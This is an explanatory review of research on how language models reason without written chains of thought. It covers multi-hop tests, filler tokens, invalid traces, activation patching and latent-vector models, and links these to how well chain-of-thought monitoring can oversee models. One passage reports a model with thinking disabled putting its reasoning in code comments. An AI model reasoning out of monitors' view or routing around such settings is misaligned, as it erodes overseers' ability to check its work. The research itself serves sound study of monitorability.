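Newer models do considerably better. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) uses a test built from real facts that models are likely to know. One two-hop question asks who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year given by 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. A third hop might ask for the day of the month on which a prizewinner was born. Greenblatt used templates with many possible answers, so guessing the most common one would score below 5%. The test also avoids phrases like "17th US president", which a model can treat as another name for Andrew Johnson.

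Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of the two-hop questions and 34% of the three-hop questions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 scored 31% and 7%, and the much older GPT-4 scored 9.7% and 3.9%. Every model scored at or near chance on four-hop questions. The scores for Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4 include some help from filler tokens, without which Gemini would have scored 46% and 18%. Gemini's scores are also less certain than the others, because users cannot switch its reasoning off. Greenblatt supplied the beginning of each reply and marked as wrong any response that included reasoning, which may have lowered the score. If the service sometimes failed to report reasoning that had taken place, the score is too high.

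In one variation, Greenblatt put the necessary facts into the prompt as tables. Given several copies of the problem and the tables, Claude Opus 4.5 made no mistakes on problems with two or three hops and got more than 75% right with four. The model evidently follows a chain much more easily when it can match text instead of retrieving each link from memory.

The second variation changed which steps depended on each other. In January 2023, Leo Gao predicted that models would continue to struggle to combine facts without chain of thought, and proposed testing them on the sum of uranium's atomic number and the mathematician Euler's age at death. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each answered correctly in all 128 attempts. On a set of such sums, Opus 4.5 scored 85.7% and Gemini 89.0%. A model can look up both facts in a sum at the same time. Greenblatt then asked for the name of the element whose atomic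 number equals the sum of two facts. This adds one lookup, but the model can't begin it until it has the sum. Accuracy fell to 7.3% for Opus 4.5 and 36.0% for Gemini.

### Addition and rhyme

A language model can run several computations at once to find a single sum. In 2025, Anthropic's interpretability researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They broke its hidden states down into features, which are recurring patterns with a recognisable meaning, and followed how each feature influenced the next. One path estimated the rough size of the sum, while another worked out only the last digit, using the fact that 6 + 9 ends in 5. Later layers combined the two results into 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the school method of carrying the one. That method works through its steps in sequence, whereas the network had run the two paths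 in parallel, which suits a limited number of layers.

The researchers also found that hidden states can represent a word well before the model writes it. They gave the same model the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote a second line about hunger that ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the end of the first line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted a feature for "green", it wrote a line that led up to that word. So the model had chosen an ending word several words ahead, and that choice affected the words before it.

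These are detailed findings about single prompts, and the researchers said their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The addition and couplet examples show that parallel calculation and planning ahead occur in a forward pass, but they can't show how much of a harder problem a model could handle this way.

### Minutes of human work

Researchers compare models across many tasks using a 50% time horizon, which is how long people need for tasks that a model completes half the time. In December 2025, Greenblatt estimated a horizon of about 3.5 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 on competition mathematics without chain of thought, with a doubling time of around nine months. At that rate, the horizon would have reached roughly 7 minutes by September 2026.

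Astra seems to have gone well past it. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* covers 37 benchmarks, 31 of which require a single-token answer, and puts Astra's horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, probably at 15 to 40 minutes. The research team had earlier forecast that horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and would reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. The post also cites a similar estimate from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, of 30 minutes on mathematics alone.

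The estimate depends heavily on an assumption about tasks that nobody ran. The researchers fitted a curve of the form

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a\,\ln\frac{t}{h}$$

where $p$ is the chance of success, $t$ is the time a person needs, $h$ is the horizon and $a$ is a negative number that sets how quickly success declines. Astra scored at least 98% on ten benchmarks and did badly on some short ones, so the curve came out almost flat, with $a = -0.276$. It gave a horizon of 2.5 hours, but for a success rate of 80% the tasks would have to be 150 times shorter, about one minute. To make the curve steeper, the team added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them. This brought the horizon down to 18.7 minutes.

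The middle estimate is between 1.1 and 1.6 hours with one imaginary benchmark, depending on the length of its tasks, and between 13 and 28 minutes with 20. A commenter on the post objected that Astra might well succeed on half of any new tasks two to four hours long. If so, Astra has no well-defined horizon, and one can say only that it would probably be above 8 minutes. The objection seems right. The horizon for GPT-5.5 is also very uncertain. Its central estimate is 3 minutes, but the interval runs from less than one minute to 62 minutes, which covers the whole range proposed for Astra.

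Accuracy on the same questions is better evidence of a jump. The table gives the percentage of correct answers without chain of thought on some of the benchmarks.

| Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---:|---:|
| Causal reasoning | 44 | 100 |
| Following a chain of lookups | 63 | 100 |
| Tracking what characters believe | 59 | 99 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 64 | 89 |
| Chess puzzles | 34 | 78 |
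| Competition mathematics | 39 | 77 |
| Abstract grid puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 1 | 55 |
| Sudoku | 25 | 31 |
| Crosswords | 14 | 24 |
| KenKen, a number puzzle | 3 | 15 |

Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks, and its average gain was 19.5 points. It still did poorly on sudoku, crosswords and KenKen, where each entry restricts the others and a solver often has to try an entry and undo it. A single horizon in minutes doesn't show how much the results varied by task. The horizon was about 15 seconds for KenKen alone and 2.6 hours for one task that involved monitoring another AI system's actions.

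The same limits are clearer when a model has to recall a chain of facts. An informal test of 24 newly written questions compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. One question required a model to identify the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in his surname and name the element with that atomic number. Astra always answered correctly, and Sol did 30% of the time. The tester then replaced the name "Belgrade" with a description, the national capital farthest down the Danube, and Astra's accuracy fell to 70%. It fell to 62% when the Danube was in turn described as the longest river through Ulm, and to 20% when Ulm was described as the city where Einstein was born. Sol scored no more than 4% on any of the longer versions.

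The tester estimated that someone who knew all the facts would need less than two minutes to answer such a question. Astra thus fails at short tasks that require a long sequence of recalls, though it solves mathematics problems that take people far longer. The questions were new, so Astra can't simply have memorised them, but it may sometimes have bypassed one of the steps.

### Why unwritten reasoning improves

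Part of the improvement appears to come from ordinary pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Developers measure success at this stage by perplexity. For a text of $N$ tokens it is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\ldots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it had to choose among ten equally likely tokens.

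OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) found that reasoning without a chain of thought improves as the pretrained model's perplexity falls. Some architecture changes also improve it. OpenAI treats this ability as one of two indicators of how well people can monitor a model through its chain of thought. The other is how much control the model has over what it writes there. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase that control. OpenAI calls both indicators imperfect but concludes that models will become harder to monitor this way as they become more intelligent.

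The link with perplexity plausibly arises because written text often leaves out the working. A textbook may list the answers to its exercises without the solutions, and a model can predict those answers well only if it has memorised them or can calculate them in one pass. Training to predict the next token therefore rewards calculation that never appears in words.

*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, December 2026) compiles evidence that the perplexity of pretrained models correlates strongly with no-CoT ability after further training. draganover also claims that lowering perplexity reliably increases this ability, and calls on all leading developers to publish how the two are related in their models. The correlation doesn't establish that lower perplexity causes the increase, because models with lower perplexity are usually also larger, with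 more layers and more training, and any of these could matter independently. Whether it is the cause hardly matters for forecasting, though. Developers will continue to reduce perplexity because doing so makes models better at nearly everything, and draganover's evidence suggests that unwritten reasoning will improve too.

The UK AI Security Institute sees a similar trend in its tests of models before companies release them. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), it reported that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had expected when the institute set out the risk in May.

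### Attempts to read a single pass

If models reason without words, researchers would like to translate the hidden states into words. An activation verbalizer is a copy of a model trained to describe one hidden state in ordinary language. A second copy learns to rebuild the hidden state from that description. It can do this accurately only if the description preserves information about the original.

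In July 2026, researchers tested whether such tools could reveal how a model solves a mathematics problem in one pass. They used publicly available verbalizers for Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. They gave the models about 900 competition problems and required immediate answers, then used the verbalizers to describe the hidden state at the last position before the answer, about two-thirds of the way through the layers. Qwen's verbalizer produced almost nothing useful. Gemma and Llama solved only 15% and 18% of the problems, so the researchers focused on the 123 easiest, of which each model solved 45.

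Before Gemma's correct answers, 76% of the descriptions at least hinted at a calculation that could have produced the answer, but only 16% resembled a chain of thought. In the best case, a problem about the slope of a line, the description contained the formula, the calculated value and the final answer. The tools were less informative about Gemma's 78 wrong answers, where a reader would most want to know what went wrong. Before those answers, 14% of the descriptions hinted at a relevant calculation and only one resembled a chain of thought.

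Even the good descriptions may be guesses. A verbalizer that can detect which problem the model is working on could invent a plausible solution to it. To check this, the testers had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, make up descriptions from the problem statements alone. The best of ten invented descriptions let the second copy rebuild the hidden state as accurately as the verbalizer's description did. The testers also varied only a price in one problem. For all three models, a fixed average of the hidden states was closer to the actual states than the tools' reconstructions were. Tools this imprecise can hardly follow arithmetic reasoning. There may also have been little reasoning to find, since models that fail on more than four problems in five may often be guessing. Nobody has yet published the same test on a model that reasons as well in one pass as Astra does.

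### Ability and habit

No-CoT tests measure what a model can do without writing out its reasoning. This restriction is hard to enforce. Many developers offer a setting that turns a model's "thinking" off, but the model may then reason in the body of its reply. With thinking off, Claude Opus 4.5 lost very little accuracy on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. However, it had access to a Python tool, and on at least one problem it wrote its chain of thought in long code comments, printed something trivial, and then did the same again. Comparing results with thinking on and off can therefore make written reasoning look less useful than it is.

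Scores can also be too low, so a failure under one prompt doesn't establish that the model lacks the ability. Opus 4.5 answered 64.7% of Greenblatt's sums of facts when it saw each question once without worked examples, but 84.7% when the prompt repeated the question five times. For Astra, the researchers had some confirmation that the ban on written reasoning held, since OpenAI's interface reported no hidden reasoning tokens in any of the 71,000 responses they collected for their tests with filler tokens.

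When a model is allowed to write out its reasoning, it may write steps for a problem it could have answered immediately. Its no-CoT score does not show whether it settled on the answer before writing or reached it while writing. The probing experiments on GPT-OSS 20B suggest that reasoning models often reach the answer while writing. Astra can solve 77% of the competition problems in a single pass, but it may solve those same problems differently when it can write.

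## Whether the content of the words matters or only the extra tokens

One view of chain of thought, close to the hypothesis Wang calls H0, is that only the extra computation matters and almost any text would work. Researchers usually test this view with filler tokens, such as a row of dots.

Filler tokens such as dots are the same whatever the model has computed, so they add room for parallel computation but no serial depth. Filler experiments therefore test whether extra parallel computation is enough. Extra serial computation requires tokens that vary with the problem, so in an ordinary language model it always comes with some content, even if nobody can read it.

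### What a row of dots can do

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, designed a task suited to filler tokens, in this case dots. In 3SUM, the model is given a list of digit strings and must determine whether any three have sums ending in 0 in every place. The strings 10, 73 and 27 qualify because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both end in 0. Twelve strings form 220 triples but only 66 pairs. At each dot, the model can add one pair in one layer and search for a third string that completes it in the next, without depending on the results at other dots. The answer position then checks whether the search succeeded at any dot.

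Pfau and colleagues trained small four-layer models from scratch. On lists of 12 strings, the model without dots got 66% right, close to chance, even though it trained for five times as many steps as the model with dots, which got everything right. In a second task, the digits had been shifted, and only the last input token specified the shift. The model had to undo the shift and count the pairs that add up to zero. It scored 78.7% when it answered immediately, 93.6% with filler that repeated the input between dots, and 95.1% with a written chain. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the filler positions can use the shift, but the positions that hold the digits can't because they come before it.

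The models learned to use dots only under special training. Half of their examples contained written chains that broke the problem into independent pairs, and the other half had dots in place of the chains. When Pfau and colleagues trained on dots alone, accuracy on lists of 14 strings stayed at about 71%, no better than without them. When later steps in the written chains relied on earlier ones, as they usually do in human reasoning, eight of nine runs did not learn to use the dots. At the time, these results made it seem unlikely that ordinary text would teach a model to use filler.

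### From no benefit to a modest one

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues replaced the chains of thought of commercial models with strings of dots, up to the length of the longest chain sampled for each question. The dots did not improve accuracy. In *Think before you speak* (2023), Goyal and colleagues prepared models for the extra tokens by inserting a special pause token at random places in the pretraining text, without training the models to predict the pauses. Models pretrained this way improved on a range of benchmarks, according to *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026). Adding pauses only during later fine-tuning gave mixed results.

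Greenblatt found in 2025 that newer models benefit from filler without any such preparation. On about 900 mostly easy competition problems, Claude Opus 4.5 got 45% right when it had to answer immediately and 51% when the prompt also included the numbers from 1 to 300. Ellipses, dummy Latin text and repeating the problem worked about as well. The model does not seem to have simply tried harder because it was told it had extra space to think. The score was still 51% when the numbers were described as distractors, and 50% when they were not explained.

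Brauer and colleagues found similar gains in two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. One task was to solve short systems of equations, such as finding $3da - 79$ given $ab = 51$ and $da = 2ab - 21$. The model has to go from 51 to 102, 81, 243 and finally 164. Filler raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi's from 18% to 36%. Although these steps depend on one another, the gains need not come from extra serial depth, because a handful of small steps fits within about 60 layers and the models sometimes completed them without filler.

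To see what happened at the dots, Brauer and colleagues passed hidden states from each layer straight to the model's final scoring step. The intermediate values of the equations appeared across the filler positions, with earlier values in lower layers and later values in higher ones. Without filler, the same sequence appeared only at the answer position. In written reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. The dots evidently let the model spread its usual single-pass calculation over more positions. The comparison was visual and covered only one task, but it fits the theory well.

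The model also used what it had stored at the dots. Brauer and colleagues took the cached results at the dots from one equation problem and inserted them into the run for another. On average, the first problem's answer rose from about 236th to 15th among the model's candidates. It became the model's answer in only 6.4% of cases, so the dots carried relevant information but usually didn't determine the answer by themselves.

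The benefit of filler has limits. Filler placed before the question did not help, which is what one would expect if the model uses the extra positions to work on the complete problem. Scrambled number sequences helped less than ordered ones, and very long filler often reduced the gain. DeepSeek improved by only three points on sums of two recalled facts. Qwen 3 480B, also a very large model, improved slightly on a spelling task and not at all on addition.

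### The same plan at two lengths

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, compared longer and shorter versions of the same reasoning instead of replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler. They had 25 models answer each question many times, then looked for pairs of chains that followed the same plan but where one had at least 1.5 times as many tokens as the other. Another language model judged whether the plans matched, with the numbers masked. The researchers did not rewrite any of the chains, so both chains in a pair were the model's natural output.

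Without this matching, longer reasoning appears to reduce accuracy. For Qwen3-4B, the correlation between length and accuracy was −0.25, largely because models write more on problems that are hard for them. Among matched pairs, the correlation almost disappeared. The table shows, for each model that judged the plans, how many percentage points more accurate the longer chains were on MATH-500, a set of competition math problems.

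| Models | Qwen3-Next as judge | Claude Opus 4.8 as judge |
|---|---:|---:|
| Independently trained reasoning models | −0.5 | −0.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill models | +1.9 | +3.2 |
| Models without reasoning training | +0.4 | −2.4 |

DeepSeek-R1-Distill, a family of smaller models that DeepSeek trained on output from its reasoning model R1, did better with longer chains. Other developers' models with the same base and teacher did not, so Wang and Reid attribute the gain to a peculiarity of the released weights. On the easier problems of GSM8K, some models without reasoning training also did better with longer chains. Mistral 7B gained 7.9 points and the smallest Qwen3 model gained 4.6.

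Wang and Reid then had a language model, which wasn't told which answers were right, label the extra text in each longer chain. Restating or elaborating a point was no more common where the longer chain won than where it lost. But in the DeepSeek family, longer chains that won were more likely to verify a step or test a result by substituting it back into the problem. Verification was also associated with success in the independently trained reasoning models. This is only an association, since nobody added or removed the checks, but it explains why the same number of extra tokens can help in one chain and do nothing in another.

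The matched pairs can't show what would happen without any reasoning, because even the shorter chain contained the whole plan. Wang and Reid partly address this in a second experiment, which gave six models GSM8K questions together with a correct solution of about 19 words, cut off before the final derivation, and required an immediate answer. Accuracy was 5 to 73 points higher than with the question alone. Part of this gain came from the calculation already done in the supplied solution.

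Wang and Reid then lengthened the solution in two ways. Padding it to about 119 words with fluent but irrelevant text changed accuracy by −2.5 to +4.9 points. Spelling out the reasoning in about 139 words gave scores 2 to 25 points higher than padding did. They conclude that filler recovers none of the benefit of longer reasoning, which is slightly too strong, because it recovered about a sixth for Mistral 7B. The six models were also far smaller than those in which Brauer and colleagues found gains from filler, so larger models might benefit more from filler.

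The remaining experiments had models rewrite chains in terse and wordy forms while preserving the calculation. The wordy version scored higher in 25 of 32 combinations of model and benchmark, typically by one to four points. That count includes every combination where it led under at least one of two methods for checking that the rewrites were equivalent. When the researchers replaced every number with a placeholder, the gap roughly tripled, which they take as evidence that the prose itself carries useful structure. It surely does in that condition, because a terse calculation without its numbers is little more than placeholders.

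### Training on the wrong reasoning

The strongest evidence against the importance of content comes from Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch to find paths through 30-by-30 mazes. The first model's training data included, before each path, a trace of the standard search algorithm A*, which recorded the squares it considered and their estimated costs. For the second model, they shuffled the traces so that each maze was paired with the trace from a different maze. They trained the third on mazes and paths alone.

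*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer, Kambhampati and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on synthetic word problems. The researchers could specify how many operations each problem required, and they trained on problems with at most 15 operations. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Test | No trace | Trace from another problem | Correct trace |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
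| Valmeekam and colleagues: mazes like those in training | 10.0 | 83.3 | 79.9 |
| The same models on cave-like mazes | 0.1 | 11.7 | 0.0 |
| Puduppully and colleagues: word problems, up to 15 operations | 87.6 | 81.7 | 100.0 |
| Word problems, exactly 15 operations | 24.7 | 19.9 | 98.8 |
| Word problems, 20 operations | 18.0 | 16.5 | 83.3 |

On the mazes, models trained on irrelevant traces did at least as well as those trained on correct ones, and far better than those trained on none. Further training by reinforcement learning widened the lead, with the irrelevant-trace model reaching 99.5% accuracy and the correct-trace model 89.6%. Valmeekam and colleagues also trained models on mixtures of the two. Replacing a few correct traces with irrelevant ones lowered accuracy, but accuracy recovered as the share of irrelevant traces grew, and it eventually matched or exceeded that of the original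 model. They conclude that consistency in the traces matters more than correctness. A model trained only on irrelevant traces can learn to ignore their content, but one trained on a mixture can't distinguish the traces it should use from those it should ignore.

On the word problems, by contrast, traces from other problems brought no benefit. Puduppully and colleagues emphasise that the model with these irrelevant traces still solved 82% of problems within the training range, but a model with no trace solved 88%. On problems with 20 operations, both models scored close to the 15% they would get by always answering zero.

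The form of the answer may account for much of the difference. A path through a maze is a long list of moves, so the model can do serial computation while writing it, whereas the answer to a word problem is a single number, so any serial work has to happen earlier. The answer's form can't be the whole explanation, because the maze model without traces also wrote its moves one at a time and reached only 10%. An irrelevant trace may serve as filler, giving the model many positions at which to process the maze before it writes its first move. The trace also changes what the model is trained to produce, and the comparison doesn't separate these effects.

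Kambhampati's group has reported a similar pattern in pretrained models. Its 2025 paper *Position*, which argues against treating intermediate tokens as thoughts, describes experiments that fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models to answer questions, where incorrect traces led to better results than correct ones. The paper also cites Dualformer, a maze model whose developers deleted steps from A* traces. This is weaker evidence, because an incomplete search of the right maze still contains plenty of information about it.

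An invalid trace can still be useful. In one condition, Puduppully and colleagues scrambled the tokens in the first few sentences of every training trace, about a fifth of the text. This kept the names and values in the trace and left the later steps intact. The model learned to reproduce the scrambled block, so its traces always failed the validity check, yet it solved 83.9% of problems with 20 operations, as many as the model trained on clean traces. When the researchers scrambled the whole trace, accuracy on these problems fell to 1.8%.

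Even a model trained on perfect traces often wrote invalid ones on harder problems. On problems with 23 operations, 31.6% of its correct answers followed a trace with at least one error. But the check also rejects wrong steps that happen to give the right number. If two quantities both equal 21 and the model adds the wrong one, the trace is invalid even though the sum is right and the next step can use it.

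In an interview for Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Kambhampati compared chains of thought to mumbling. People sometimes mutter to jog their memory, and the exact words hardly matter as long as they bring back something useful. His hypothesis is that intermediate tokens make it easier for a model to retrieve a plausible solution from what it absorbed in training. The results on longer word problems are evidence against a general version of this hypothesis, because text in the right style about the wrong problem should have helped the model retrieve a solution at least a little, and it did not.

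All these experiments changed the training data. A different test is to change the text that an already trained model reads. A model trained only on irrelevant traces can adapt its weights to solve the problem without them. Its success shows that the task can be done without meaningful text, but not that a model with ordinary training ignores its own text, since that model has learned to use the results it writes down. In the experiments with supplied solutions, Wang and Reid replaced one correct step with an incorrect one, and accuracy on GSM8K fell by 5 to 20 points. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require common sense, models did 9 to 34 points worse with a corrupted solution than with no solution.

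### Chains of thought that nobody can read

Reinforcement learning usually rewards only the answer, so if the content of the reasoning mattered little, one might expect the text to decay during training. Some reasoning models do write strange text. OpenAI's o3, for example, produced phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". A commenter on *the unintelligibility is ours notes on chain of thought* attributes these phrases to drift, because nothing in training rewarded o3 for writing like a person. The commenter doubts that they are a more efficient language, since an efficient language would hardly repeat a word several times in a row. This is plausible, but it doesn't establish what the words do for the model.

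In a 2025 paper, Jose reported that R1 often wrote illegible chains and still got answers right, but the measurements depended on which company ran the model. *r1 cot illegibility revisited* reports a rerun of the main experiment with Jose's code and a different provider. In both versions, R1 answered 100 difficult science questions three times each, and GPT-4o rated how illegible the reasoning was. With the original provider, a fifth of the chains scored 7 or more, the range that included complete gibberish. With the new provider, none scored above 5. The share of correct answers rose from 36.6% to 40.5%, and the share of incorrect ones fell from 40.3% to 28.8%, with the rest partly correct.

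The comparison is clearest on the questions that had produced the worst text, where the original provider's R1 was wrong 78% of the time and the new provider's 48%. A faulty installation of the model probably damaged both the reasoning and the answers. Jose replied that the new results were convincing and that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims.

Jose also raised the possibility, which the repeat doesn't exclude, that illegible text could be worse than legible text but still better than no text. In another of Jose's tests, with 100 samples for each of 100 questions, legibility had very little overall correlation with accuracy, though the provider's fault may also have affected that test. To settle this, someone would have to stop R1 where the text becomes illegible and compare its answers with those it gives after continuing.

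### What a position holds besides its word

Each position in a chain of thought also has hidden states, which may contain much more information than the word at that position. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, tested how much of a solution these states contain. They ran Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on each GSM8K problem twice, once with a chain of thought and once with an instruction to give only the answer. They then copied the hidden state of a single token from the chain-of-thought run into the last prompt position of the answer-only run, at the same layer, and let the model continue.

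Llama solved 8.7% of the problems when it answered directly and 84.6% with a chain of thought. At least one patch produced the right answer for 99.5% of the problems, including all but six of the roughly 200 on which Llama's own chain had failed. But this criterion is very lenient, because the researchers tried every token at every second layer, which gave them about 1,600 attempts at a problem with a 100-token chain. On average, 18% to 33% of patches worked, depending on the layer, and successful patches were much rarer when the original chain had failed.

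When Mehrafarin and colleagues replaced the successful patches with random vectors of the same size, the model still reached the right answer in 20.7% of cases, so disturbing the direct-answer run was sometimes enough. The other four-fifths of the successes depended on what the hidden state contained.

The patched model often ignored the instruction and wrote out its reasoning. It was right 62.5% of the time when it wrote a full chain of thought, but only 10.8% of the time when it gave just a final answer, hardly better than with no patch. Patches from the first quarter of the original chain worked best. When the model had enough room to write, a single choice of position and layer in that quarter sufficed for 80% of the problems. The model can have completed little of the calculation that early in the chain, so such a patch probably works largely by starting the model on a step-by-step solution,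 perhaps with a rough plan.

Consistent with this reading, patches from verbs succeeded 41.8% of the time, compared with only 13.2% for patches from the numbers used in a calculation. Mehrafarin and colleagues show that useful information can survive in the hidden states of a failed chain of thought, but they provide much less evidence that the model can turn that information into an answer without writing more words.

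### Where positions are enough

The number of operations in a word problem roughly indicates when the trace's content becomes necessary. The model that Puduppully and colleagues trained on traces from other problems solved nearly every problem with up to four operations and 82% to 96% of those with five to seven. It solved 30% of those with eleven operations and 20% of those with fifteen. Nothing in its trace could help it solve the current problem, so it had to compute the answer in its layers, which could handle only short calculations.

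Extra tokens, even meaningless ones, are enough when the work divides into independent parts, as in 3SUM, or when its dependent steps fit within the model's layers, as in the short systems of equations. The model must also have learned to use them, through special training in small models and apparently through ordinary pretraining in some very large ones. A calculation with more dependent steps than the layers can handle needs tokens that carry intermediate results. Checking a result also requires tokens with content, because a row of dots contains nothing to check it against. On common-sense questions, where chains of thought add little, more text can lower accuracy, as Wang and Reid's wordier solutions did on StrategyQA for two of the four models they tested.

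A typical chain may contain very little necessary content. Wang and Reid shortened a model's own reasoning from about 300 words to 27 while preserving the calculation, and they detected no loss of accuracy on 300 problems.

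## Models that loop hidden states instead of writing words

If a 27-word chain of thought can replace a 300-word one, a few vectors might replace the words entirely. Developers have tried this in two main ways. COCONUT and CODI models add positions after the question, as a written chain does, but fill them with vectors instead of tokens. Looped transformers such as Huginn and Ouro run some of their layers several times at each position, without adding positions.

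### Feeding the last hidden state back in

A COCONUT or CODI model reads the question and then a marker token that switches it to latent reasoning. It takes the hidden state from its top layer at the last position and uses it as the input at the next position, where an ordinary model would put the vector for a token. It repeats this for a fixed number of steps, usually six, until a second marker switches it back to writing and it gives the answer. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* expresses the loop as

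$$h_t = F(x, e_1, \ldots, e_t), \qquad e_{t+1} = g(h_t)$$

where $x$ is the question, $F$ is a full pass through the model, $h_t$ is the top-layer hidden state at the last position and $e_{t+1}$ is the next input. In COCONUT, $g$ leaves the vector as it is, while CODI puts it through a small two-layer network. Every step runs through all the layers. For GPT-2 Small, an old 12-layer model that researchers often use in these experiments, six steps add up to 72 layers of serial depth.

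Nobody knows in advance what the vectors should contain, so both methods start from written solutions. A COCONUT model first learns to write its steps. At each later stage of training, a latent step replaces one more written step, until only latent steps and the answer remain. A CODI model learns two tasks at once. As a teacher it writes out the steps and the answer, and as a student it answers after its latent steps. Leaving aside the weights on each term, training minimises

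$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{teacher}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{student}} + \lVert h_{\text{student}} - h_{\text{teacher}} \rVert_1$$

The first two terms measure errors in the text, and the third measures the distance between the two hidden states just before the answer. Only the student adjusts to reduce that distance, so it learns to reach the state the written steps would have produced.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, trained both kinds of model and compared them with models that write their steps and models that answer immediately. The tests included arithmetic word problems and ProsQA, which gives a list of statements such as "every A is a B" and asks which of two categories something belongs to. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

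| Method | Arithmetic, GPT-2 Small | Arithmetic, Llama 3.2 1B | ProsQA, GPT-2 Small | ProsQA, Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Immediate answer | 16.8 | 30.1 | 76.0 | 87.8 |
| Written steps | 41.6 | 59.4 | 74.2 | 95.2 |
| COCONUT | 33.1 | 35.7 | 98.0 | 97.6 |
| CODI | 42.2 | 56.0 | 81.6 | 99.0 |

CODI came close to written reasoning on arithmetic, while COCONUT did much worse. Other researchers had reported 45.3% for COCONUT with the same Llama model, so its arithmetic score depends on details of training. Both latent methods beat written reasoning on ProsQA. They also used fewer tokens on arithmetic. GPT-2 Small produced about 31 tokens per problem when it wrote its steps, compared with 9 for COCONUT and 12 for CODI, counting each latent step as a token.

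COCONUT's latent steps add positions, and therefore computation, so a fair comparison with immediate answers has to account for them. *Observable Patterns* includes a control model trained in the same stages as COCONUT, but with learned pause tokens in place of latent steps. The control did roughly the same amount of computation but didn't feed its top layer's output back into the bottom layer. On arithmetic, the GPT-2 version of COCONUT scored 35.7% and the control 26.4%. On ProsQA, they scored 98.0% and 95.4%. Feeding the vectors back therefore added about nine points on arithmetic and only 2.6 on ProsQA.

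A newer method refines all its vectors together instead of producing them one after another. In *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching*, Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos (2026) compressed written solutions into eight vectors and trained a model to create such vectors from random noise over 20 rounds of refinement. The best version reached 97% of the accuracy of written reasoning in a quarter of the time.

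Ouali and colleagues also found a sign that words still help. In one configuration, the model was right 40.8% of the time when it answered directly from its vectors. When a second model of about the same size turned those vectors back into written steps, the final answers were right 46.7% of the time. They attribute the improvement to the second model writing token by token, which means it can turn a slightly inaccurate vector into a well-formed solution.

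### Taking the latent steps away

A latent reasoning model may owe its accuracy to its training and hardly use its latent steps. To test this, Dilgren and Wiegreffe cut the latent steps short and made the models answer. On ProsQA and an easier logic test, the models almost always gave the same answer with no latent steps. Models that wrote their reasoning needed 47% to 98% of it before their answers settled. On arithmetic, the latent models needed some of their steps, though a smaller share than the models that wrote their reasoning.

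*Observable Patterns* reports a similar test on GPT-2 Small. The figures are again percentages of correct answers.

| Model | ProsQA | ProsQA, steps removed | Arithmetic | Arithmetic, steps removed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| COCONUT | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |
| Pause tokens | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |
| COCONUT, stages mixed | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |

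The model in the last row kept seeing examples from other stages throughout training, and it did better on arithmetic when its latent steps were removed. Examples from the earliest stage have no latent steps and a full written solution, so removing the steps may have prompted the model to write out its solution. That would explain why its score was almost as high as the 41.9% of an ordinary chain-of-thought model.

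Removing a step can't settle whether the model used it, because a model may have a second route to the answer that takes over when the first disappears. The researchers behind *Observable Patterns* therefore tried activation patching, copying hidden states from a first run into a second run on a question with a different answer. They scored each copy by

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{patched}}}{D_{\text{unpatched}}}$$

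where $D$ is the distance between the model's predictions and those of the first run. A score of 1 means that the copy fully restored the first run's output. On ProsQA, copying the latent steps restored nothing, while copying the hidden states at the question restored a great deal. On arithmetic, copying all the latent steps together worked best for COCONUT and CODI, even though the rest of the input still belonged to the other question.

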